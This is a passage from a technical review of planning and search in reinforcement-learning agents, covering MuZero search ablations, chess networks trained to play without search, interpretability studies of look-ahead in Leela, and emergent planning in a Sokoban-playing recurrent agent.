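| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
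| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| Hero | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |

Only Acrobot and Go strongly needed search at test time. Against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, the Go agent won 72% of its games with search and 40% without it. In Sokoban, the agent failed to solve 3% of puzzles with search and 15% without it. That difference is large if failures have serious consequences, although the Sokoban score of 88.1 without search suggests a mild effect.

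Hamrick and colleagues also varied the number of search simulations used by trained agents on the seven tasks other than Go. Searching with the usual 10 to 50 simulations gave 7.4 points more than not searching. Raising the number to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points. With longer searches, scores rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but fell in Minipacman.

Errors in the learned model seem to explain little of the loss in most of these tasks, even though they accumulate in longer searches. Replacing the model with the true simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points over the baseline, even with 625 simulations. Ms. Pacman was the exception, with a score that more than doubled. Some of that gain may be unfair, because the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the agent can't see.

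### Why two steps can be enough

The search that trains the policy can be shallow. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps during training, kept the number of simulations the same, and tested the resulting policies without search. In most tasks the limit made little difference. Deeper trees were better in Sokoban and Go, though two steps still gave reasonable results. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse.

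A shallow search can work because the value function carries information from states beyond the search's depth, just as each round of Bellman updates in the column of squares passed the reward's value one square further up. Over many rounds of training, short searches can replace a long one, provided the agent reaches the reward often enough to start the process.

The number of simulations mattered more than search depth. Policies trained with very few simulations were generally weaker, though two were enough to learn well in some Ms. Pacman settings. Too many hurt performance in several tasks. Schrittwieser and colleagues had also trained MuZero on Ms. Pacman with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions. It learned an effective policy, but agents trained with more simulations did much better.

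MuZero's model doesn't have to predict observations, so these results might have been peculiar to that kind of model. To check, Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss on five of the tasks and retrained three of the variants. Early learning was faster on every task except Humanoid, but the pattern of search's contribution stayed the same. The clearest change was in Acrobot, where the Learn variant had previously earned no reward and now earned some, apparently because its original model had been too poor to supply useful targets.

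### Replacing the planner

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether MuZero's planner could be replaced while keeping the same model and value function. They swapped its tree search for breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when they replaced the learned model with the true simulator, so errors in the learned model can't be the main cause.

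Sokoban has five actions, so a search with five simulations tries each action once, and the agent takes the one whose outcome has the highest estimated value. This did substantially worse than following the policy network without search.

Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value function is unreliable after actions that the policy avoids. An invented example shows how much harm this can do. The policy gives one move a probability of 0.96 and each of the other four 0.01. The preferred move succeeds 90% of the time, and the others 60%. The value network is right about the preferred move, but its estimate for each of the others is equally likely to be 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low.

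Breadth-first search then chooses the likely move only if all four other estimates are too low, which happens one time in 16. Its overall success rate is 62%, compared with 89% for the policy alone. The errors average zero, but the search picks the highest estimate, so it favors moves whose estimates are too high.

MuZero's ordinary search mostly avoids this problem because the policy prior steers it away from unlikely moves. In the example, a search of 25 simulations would not normally try the other four moves.

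Besides changing the order of exploration, the breadth-first planner ignored the policy prior, backed up the highest value it found instead of the average, and chose its final action by value instead of visit count. All three changes make it more vulnerable to overestimates, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The value function also wasn't retrained on the states the new planner reached, which might have corrected many of the errors.

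He et al. removed both the policy prior and the value network, so the failures they observed could come from the model. The breadth-first test uses the simulator, which removes the model's errors but not the value function's. MuZero's policy prior therefore has to keep the search away from both kinds of error, and correcting the model alone is not enough to let another planner replace MuZero's.

### Go keeps its search

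The Go results look very different from the Atari ones. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, then compared it with its network alone, playing the most probable move. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 without search. A 200-point gap corresponds to the stronger player winning about 75% of games. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the raw network would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

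AlphaGo Zero's raw network was still a good player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the search-based program that beat the European champion in 2015. The network had learned a great deal about Go through distillation, yet search still added far more than it did in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. AlphaGo Zero's use of the real rules in its search doesn't explain the difference, because MuZero's learned model also supported much longer searches in Go than it had trained with.

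Search helps when the policy network's first choice can be improved on and the model and value function are accurate enough for the search to find something better. Go meets both conditions. Games soon reach positions that the network has never seen, where the position of one stone can reverse the result, and the rules are regular enough for a model to learn well. In most of the Atari and control tasks, the trained policy seems to have left little room for improvement. Consistent with this, *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari results with an agent that learned a model as an extra training signal but acted directly from its policy network.

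Acrobot fits this account less well. It has so few variables that a network should be able to store a good response to every situation. Its reward is sparse and balancing the pendulum takes precision, so small errors in the policy may be unusually harmful. Without search, the policy also sampled its actions at random, which could be enough to upset the balance.

Search should also help more in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and moving them to new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Search with the simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But those agents still did much worse than agents trained on the test mazes, and even with the simulator, scores had begun to fall at 3,125 simulations. Search could make up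 for only a small part of what the policy and value networks had not learned.

### Learning from two simulations

Small searches are weak partly because of how MuZero turns visits into training targets. Danihelka et al. (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy if the search doesn't visit every action at the root.

Suppose a policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three actions with values of 0, 0 and 1. With two simulations, MuZero's formula selects each of the first two actions once, so the visit shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Training the policy on these shares lowers its expected value from 0.2 to 0.

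Danihelka and colleagues' method adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's probability and takes the actions with the highest totals. This samples actions without repeats, favoring the more probable ones. The search divides its simulations among the sampled actions and drops the less promising half of those remaining at each stage. In the example, a sample of two actions includes the third action 49% of the time. If the search always ranks it above the other sampled action, the expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

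*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* reports that the resulting agents matched the state of the art in Go, chess and Atari and did significantly better than earlier agents with few simulations. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) adapted the method to a puzzle game with random events and found that the agent learned well with only two simulations per move.

These results complicate the finding that small training searches produce weak policies, because choosing and using simulations better removes part of the weakness. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero and MuZero variants, notes that more simulations can still improve the Gumbel versions, particularly when the search looks relatively far ahead. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists reliable value estimates among the conditions for guaranteed improvement, and the breadth-first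 test shows what can happen without them.

### Does the pattern hold in newer agents?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find that planning during training helps. They give less support to the idea that a trained agent can usually drop its planner, but none of them repeats Hamrick and colleagues' comparison across tasks.

The main counterexample is TD-MPC2, a control agent that plans in a self-predictive latent space. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared TD-MPC2's planner with its policy network on running tasks for a walker, a humanoid and a dog. The planner did better, and the paper attributes much of TD-MPC2's performance on complex bodies to planning at test time. By contrast, MuZero's policy without search kept about 95% of full performance on Cheetah and 88% on Humanoid.

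A likely reason is that TD-MPC2 doesn't distill its search into its policy, which learns from the value function instead of the planner's choices. The value function estimates the return of this policy, which is weaker than the planner, so the planner scores the final states of its plans with values that are wrong for its own behavior.

The planner also determines which mistakes the agent can correct. If the value function overestimates a state, an agent that simply follows its values will go there and discover the error. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) explains that a planner may search further ahead and avoid that state, so the error stays in the value function. It trains the policy to stay close to the planner's stored action choices. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds on this method and also changes the value function's targets and the values the planner uses at the end of each plan.

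*Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value function on episodes from a much stronger policy. A version trained without planning greatly underestimated the episodes' value and predicted nearly the same number for each one, while a version trained with planning underestimated it by much less. This agrees with the earlier finding that search improves training partly by collecting better data.

In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much a board-game network retains of the rules given to its search. They gave an AlphaZero-style search tactical rules, such as blocking an opponent who is about to complete five in a row, and later removed them. The network never received the rules as input, so it could learn them only from the search's choices and the games that followed.

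| Correct defensive moves, percent | Gomoku | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without rules, tested without | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Trained with rules, tested without | 26.3 | 33.8 |
| Trained with rules, tested with | 100.0 | 99.6 |

The networks learned some of the behavior, but most of it disappeared without the rules. In a separate evaluation, training with the rules improved defense by 17.3 points on familiar kinds of position but by only 1.3 on new ones. The near-perfect scores in the last row are less impressive than they look because the rules restrict the search to forcing moves whenever any exist.

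Li and colleagues removed the rules but kept a search of 32 simulations in every test, so the middle row doesn't show how the networks would perform without search. Before any search, the probability the network assigned to tactical moves rose from 0.3% to 24.0% in Go, but only from 2.5% to 3.4% in Gomoku. The improvement in Gomoku may therefore have depended on the ordinary search amplifying a small change in the network.

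*Look Before You Leap* (2026) takes a middle course between a full search and a single answer. It starts from a frozen vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into actions, and uses tree search to generate training data for a separate evaluator. At test time, the frozen model proposes several actions and the evaluator chooses among them. On a navigation benchmark, success rose from 39.2% with a single proposal to 56.1%. An evaluator trained without the search data reached 50.8%, so about a third of the gain depended on search during training, and most of the rest came from comparing several actions.

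## Chess networks that play without search

MuZero's policy network learns from search and is designed to be used with search during play. Researchers can also train a network on an existing engine's evaluations and then have it play without search. Chess is a demanding test of this approach because, as in Go, almost every game soon reaches positions the network did not see in training.

### Fifteen billion evaluations

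For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) downloaded 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site. They used Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that searches, to evaluate each legal move in about 530 million positions, at 50 milliseconds per move. The evaluations produced 15.3 billion action values and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

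Stockfish scores a move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted each score x into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368x))

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" converts evaluations of chess positions into win percentages, so an advantage of one pawn becomes 59% and an advantage of five pawns 86%. It divides the range from 0 to 100% into 128 bins and trains a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the right bin from a position and a move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, without computing the position that the move leads to, and takes the move with the highest expected value.

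The network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, it reached 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

The training data label every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so mate in three looks no better than mate in five, and the network could switch between winning plans without completing one. When the network's top five moves all had predicted chances above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and to choose among them. The rating of 2895 was therefore achieved with a search engine's help in some won positions.

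Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs. The ratings are on a different scale from the one for games against people.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight network | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6 |
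| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8 |

The new network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but it is rated 171 points lower, so it would score only about 27% in games between them. It would score about 4% against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, when Leela uses search. A puzzle takes a few moves and has one clearly best answer, whereas small errors can add up over a full game.

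The players differ in training data, network size and access to earlier moves, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of search. The two rows for Leela come closer, with 400 simulations adding 566 points. In how much search helps, chess is more like Go than like the Atari games in which MuZero lost little without search.

The network can't have memorized most of its answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data. Depth also seems to matter. Among small networks with the same number of weights, those with four layers solved 40.5% of puzzles and those with eight solved 79.5%. However, networks with two layers did better than those with four, and going from 16 to 32 didn't help. More layers allow more steps of calculation, which a learned search would need, but so would many other methods.

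### Closing part of the gap

The original training loss treated the 128 bins as unrelated categories, so if the correct value was 60%, it could penalize a prediction of 61% as much as one of 5%. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) used a loss called HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over about six neighboring bins and so penalizes near misses less. With this change, the network's puzzle score nearly matched that of AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

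Ruoss and colleagues adopted the new loss in a revised version of their paper, and the results above reflect this change. In their own comparison on smaller networks, puzzle accuracy rose from 80.6% to 82.0%, but the share of ordinary positions in which the network chose Stockfish's best move stayed at about 62%.

A network better suited to the chessboard made a larger difference to the amount of computation needed. A transformer's attention heads let each part of its input draw information from the others, and in Leela's transformers each part is one of the 64 squares. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) let the network learn a separate relation for every pair of squares, because a bishop can affect a distant square on its diagonal but not the square directly beside the bishop.

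Their largest network, with 243 million weights, was trained on 500 million games that an older Leela network played using search. By playing the move with the highest policy probability, it reached a rating of 2347 with one-thirtieth of the computation that the 270-million-weight network needs. It was still trained by distillation, although its teacher was a search guided by a similar network.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) reintroduced search in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a language model with 2.7 billion weights on game records written as text. Given a position and a move, it can output the next position, the legal moves and their values, so it works as a world model, a policy and a value function.

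In Schultz and colleagues' external version, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search and uses the language model to predict each new position. This version reached grandmaster level while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. In the internal version, the model writes out a search tree and then its chosen move. It was trained on example trees up to three moves deep, and it played better when it could write larger trees. Anyone can read this search in the model's output, but the model was taught the procedure and didn't develop it on its own.

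### Extra queens and missing kings

If a network has learned a general method for chess, it should cope with positions unlike those in its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained another 270-million-weight network on Ruoss and colleagues' positions. They first removed every board that had more pieces of a type than a player starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on the same color of square. The network learned only to imitate Stockfish's best move, and it could choose illegal moves.

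| Test positions | Legal moves, percent | Stockfish's first choice, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Game positions with too many pieces of a type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Two kings, 2–4 white rooks, 3–15 white knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

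The network still followed the rules well in unfamiliar positions. All four of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their own king. The quality of its moves fell much more, though agreement with Stockfish exaggerates the drop in some rows because a move can be good without being Stockfish's choice. An opening position has many reasonable moves, and a player with a dozen knights against a bare king probably has many winning ones.

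Whole games are a better measure. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Yet its Lichess ratings in the two variants were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on memorized openings, which Chess960 makes useless, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

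Horde changes the goal as well as the starting position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network came last, but it won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. It had learned from ordinary chess that capturing pieces is usually good, which happened to suit Black's new goal. The network had no input that could specify that goal. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde, but programmers have written a version with the new rules and goal.

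This network was much weaker than the one rated 2895, so better training may achieve more than its failures suggest. The results suggest that it learned fairly general rules for how pieces move, but that its ability to choose good moves depended more on the positions it had trained on.

### Future moves inside Leela

A network's games aren't enough to show how it chooses its moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer policy network from Leela with 109 million weights. They turned off Leela's tree search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass.

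The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions last at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. They discarded puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that the full network got wrong, because its computations might have involved a different line. This left 22,500 puzzles.

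In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's later move should influence its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the strong network's choice of move but barely affected the weak one's. They then ran the strong network on the original position and replaced its activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the changed position. If the correct move became much less likely, the replaced activations had contained information the network needed to find that move.

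In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

Each attention head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers that determine how much information each square takes from every square. To trace where the information goes, Jenner and colleagues next changed the head L12H12, setting to zero the one number that controls how much information passes from the third move's destination square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 numbers together had much less effect.

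Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece. In the example, the rook heads could compute what a rook on h4 would attack. When Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads for the piece that moved there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

A probe trained to predict the third move's destination from the network's activations was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. A probe shows only that the information is present, but the patching experiments show that the network also uses it.

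The puzzles are far from typical chess. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for some positions and along a single line of play. They didn't identify the algorithm that produces it or test whether the network compares several lines.

### Longer lines and alternatives

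*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves (the player's own third and fourth). Probes identified the destination of the seventh move more often than in a random network, but their accuracy was low. L12H12 also mattered for these later moves. It responded to similar patterns of captures wherever they occurred in the sequence, which suggests that the network uses the same mechanism for them.

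Cruz also found that the mechanism depends on the type of position. L12H12 was most important when the opponent captured the piece the player moved first and the player's next move went to a different square, especially if that move gave checkmate. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

To test whether the network evaluates more than one line, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which it gave two good first moves roughly equal probabilities. Patching the third move's destination in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, so the later moves in both lines influence its choice.

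The opponent's replies are harder to find. Probes can detect some information about them, but patching a reply's destination square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle where that square was distinct. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. An ordinary chess search would still depend on them, because a sacrifice is good only if it works against the best defense.

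### When the right move loses out

A network can find the right move in an earlier layer and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations from each of Leela's layers directly to its policy output to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles that some earlier layer solved but the full network didn't, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved.

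Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Its look-ahead seemed intact. The third move's destination still had an unusually large effect, and probes could predict it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Leela's value output, which shares most of the network with its policy, was higher for the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases.

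The network probably makes this mistake because these positions never came up in training. The training objective doesn't explain it. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's original training search on these puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the network would have learned to play that move if it had trained on these positions.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten puzzles to a learned preference for safety. From the middle layers to the last ones, the network gives more weight to protecting its own king and less to attacking. They calculated a direction in its activations that corresponds to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way just before the last layer. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 92.4%, up from 88.6%, gaining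 519 and losing 129.

This is good evidence that caution affects these choices, but the intervention does more than undo an override, because it also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks more often than normal games do, so making the network bolder would help even where its look-ahead had failed. In normal play, the last layer raised the network's tournament rating from 1670 to 2268.

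### Look-ahead without a replaceable goal

Looking ahead means using information about future moves to choose the present one. Search also requires generating alternatives, judging where each leads and comparing the results. Cruz's experiments with two-line puzzles come closer to showing this in Leela, but nobody has found the step where the network compares the results. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

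In the knight puzzle, for instance, Leela might work through the three moves in order, or it might have learned that a knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook can reach a certain square near the king. Patching h4 would make the knight move less likely in either case. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, where familiar patterns would mislead it but a calculation using the new rules would still work.

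Even if the network ran a full search, its goal might not be separate from that search. Stockfish's goal is separate, since a programmer can change the scoring to reward losing pieces and the same search will then look for ways to lose them. To show that Leela has a similar structure, researchers would have to change a limited part of the network and find that its look-ahead now selected moves for a different goal. Steering Leela away from safety shifted the balance between attack and defense but didn't give it a different goal.

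Leela shows that a network can develop look-ahead without a planner in its design, and that the mechanism can be specific enough for a single number in one attention head to affect it. But Leela had substantial help from training targets produced by an earlier network's tree search, and from an input that encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. These experiments therefore can't establish whether reward alone would produce planning. Researchers have reported that it did in a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban.

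## A Sokoban agent with no built-in model or planner

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Unlike Leela, it trained on reward alone, with no search to learn from. It has a policy and a value function but no built-in world model or planner.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes, one square at a time, onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. A box can also block a corridor or fill the only target that another box could have reached. The player may not notice such a mistake until many moves later. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

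### A memory shaped like the board

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built the DRC from convolutional LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. In the convolutional version, the memory is a grid with one position for each square of the board, and each position holds 32 numbers, one per channel. The network updates each position from its own contents and those of its eight neighbors, using the same small table of weights, a 3 × 3 kernel, everywhere on the board.

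The main version stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times, called ticks, before every move. The memory then carries over to the next move. Information travels one square per convolution, but a shortcut summarizes each channel over the whole board and sends the summary to every position. A small final network turns the result into action probabilities and a value estimate.

The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. As in Dreamer, the policy learns by comparing returns with the value function's estimates. The loss has no term for predicting the next observation, and the trained agent chooses its moves from the policy output without using the value estimate.

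### Behavior that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues tested the network for three abilities that a planning agent should have: generalizing to new situations, learning from little data and benefiting from extra time to think. They didn't look for a planner inside it.

The agent solved more new levels than any of the alternatives they trained, including several designed for planning:

| Agent | Design | Solved after 20 million steps, percent | Solved after 1 billion steps, percent |
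|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Three layers, three ticks | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet | Deep convolutional network, no memory | 14 | 96 |
| CNN | Ordinary convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | Simulates futures in a learned model | 21 | 84 |
| Flat LSTM | Memory without a grid | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | Network shaped like a search tree | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | Network shaped like repeated Bellman updates | 12 | 56 |

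I2A had reached 90% in its developers' own experiments, which used a different training setup, so its score here may understate what it can do.

When Guez and colleagues limited training to 10,000 levels, the DRC's solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. A DRC trained on levels with four boxes lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven.

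Researchers tested the effect of thinking time by making trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The observation didn't change, so the agent gained only extra computation. This raised the DRC's success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5% but did not help a flat LSTM.

These results fit a network that plans, but they also fit one that uses many good rules of thumb that take a few ticks to settle.

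### Reading the plan from the memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. An agent plans, in their definition, if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained their own DRC and looked for two facts about each square of the board:

- the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
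- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

Both facts concern the future, so the researchers could label a square only after the agent had finished the episode. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the memory. The simplest probe uses only the 32 numbers stored at one position and has 160 weights. It did far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the eight neighboring positions barely helped, so the network stores its predictions about a square at that square's position.

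The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these routes from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target until they met a box's route, and several could grow during the same tick. The researchers compare this to a bidirectional search that works on many routes in parallel.

The routes also changed. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would have blocked the corridor and left another box and target out of reach. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route. In another level, two boxes were initially headed for the same target. One could reach no other target, and the network rerouted the other box.

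These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and they come from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. The evidence that plans improve is more systematic. When the agent had to stand still for five steps (15 ticks), the probes predicted its later behavior with steadily increasing accuracy, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

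Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses what the probes found by editing the memory and observing what the agent did. Each probe has a direction in the 32-number space for each answer, such as "down" or "never". Adding an answer's direction to the memory at one position makes the network represent that answer for the corresponding square.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent walked these routes to reach the boxes, and in the other it pushed a box along them. The agent takes the short route by default. To steer it onto the long route, the researchers added "never" to squares along the short route at every step. They also added the direction that starts the long route, until the agent had followed that direction. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

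| Success, percent | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Each set had 200 levels, but these were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. The random directions were the same size as the real ones, and their success varied widely between draws. Even so, the real directions worked much better. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the new route, which suggests that the edit changed the plan and not just the next move.

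The probes also became accurate at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. This is weaker evidence, because many things improve together early in training.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried similar interventions on another DRC, using 24,000 situations from difficult standard levels. Changing the represented direction of a box changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted success in any one of the alternative directions and excluded pushes that would obviously ruin the level. For the agent's own direction, the corresponding rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The network seems to plan mainly how the boxes will move and to work out the agent's path from that. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually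 returned to a better plan.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The same agent sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box. It loses 0.1 points per step in this version of the game, so training should have removed the habit unless it had some benefit. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the benefit is extra computation. The penalty for a short loop is a few tenths of a point, far less than the 10 points for finishing, which the agent forfeits if it pushes a box into the wrong corner.

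Most of the 13,702 loops recorded on medium-difficulty levels began in the first five steps, when the plan is least complete. On hard levels, the decoded plan had an F1 accuracy score of 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them.

Standing still can replace walking in circles. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers made the agent wait out the length of a loop it was about to start, in at least 60% of levels it then made the same moves it would have made after the loop, for 30 steps or more. They also retrained the network with an option to wait that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent waited instead of walking, but the total number of steps it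 spent looping or waiting stayed roughly constant.

The agent's plan was also less short-sighted after extra thinking. In levels that it solved only with six thinking steps, the agent placed its first box about four steps too early without these steps.

The experiments show that training favored the loops because they gave the network time. The researchers call this "pacing", which suggests a decision to stop and think, but the experiments don't show that the network detects when it needs time. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop did only slightly better than one that always gave the same answer, so the agent may just loop while no push has a strong enough signal.

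### Channels that hold paths and kernels that extend them

Probes combine many numbers, some of which may only be correlated with the plan. Several of the same researchers did without probes in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025). They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and labeled 59 of them path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means a box on that square will go right.

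To check the labels, they erased a group of channels' memory of the previous step, while still letting those channels respond to the current board. Erasing the path channels' memory cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, and erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's move 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than using the earlier probes did.

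Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others extend further ahead. This lets two boxes cross the same square in different directions at different times. A long-term channel stores the later push and passes it to a short-term channel once the earlier push is over.

The network builds paths with kernels that copy activity from one square to the next. Suppose a corridor has six squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 5. The input layers first activate "box right" at squares 1 and 5. A forward kernel then copies the activity from 1 to 2, while a backward kernel copies it from 5 to 4. A second round fills square 3 from both sides and completes the path. Extending the path from the box alone would have taken four rounds.

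Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative numbers that keep paths from spreading into them.

The same negative numbers let the network back out of dead ends. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing back from the target passed a junction, turned a corner and ran into a wall. The negative activity at the wall spread back along the path and weakened it until the other branch at the junction took over. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit kept the neighboring part of the path active in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

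The network may find two routes for one box. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, so the strongest suppresses the others. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but a slight difference soon eliminated one. Removing the inhibiting connections left both active. This competition appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four other networks with different random seeds developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them also developed the competition.

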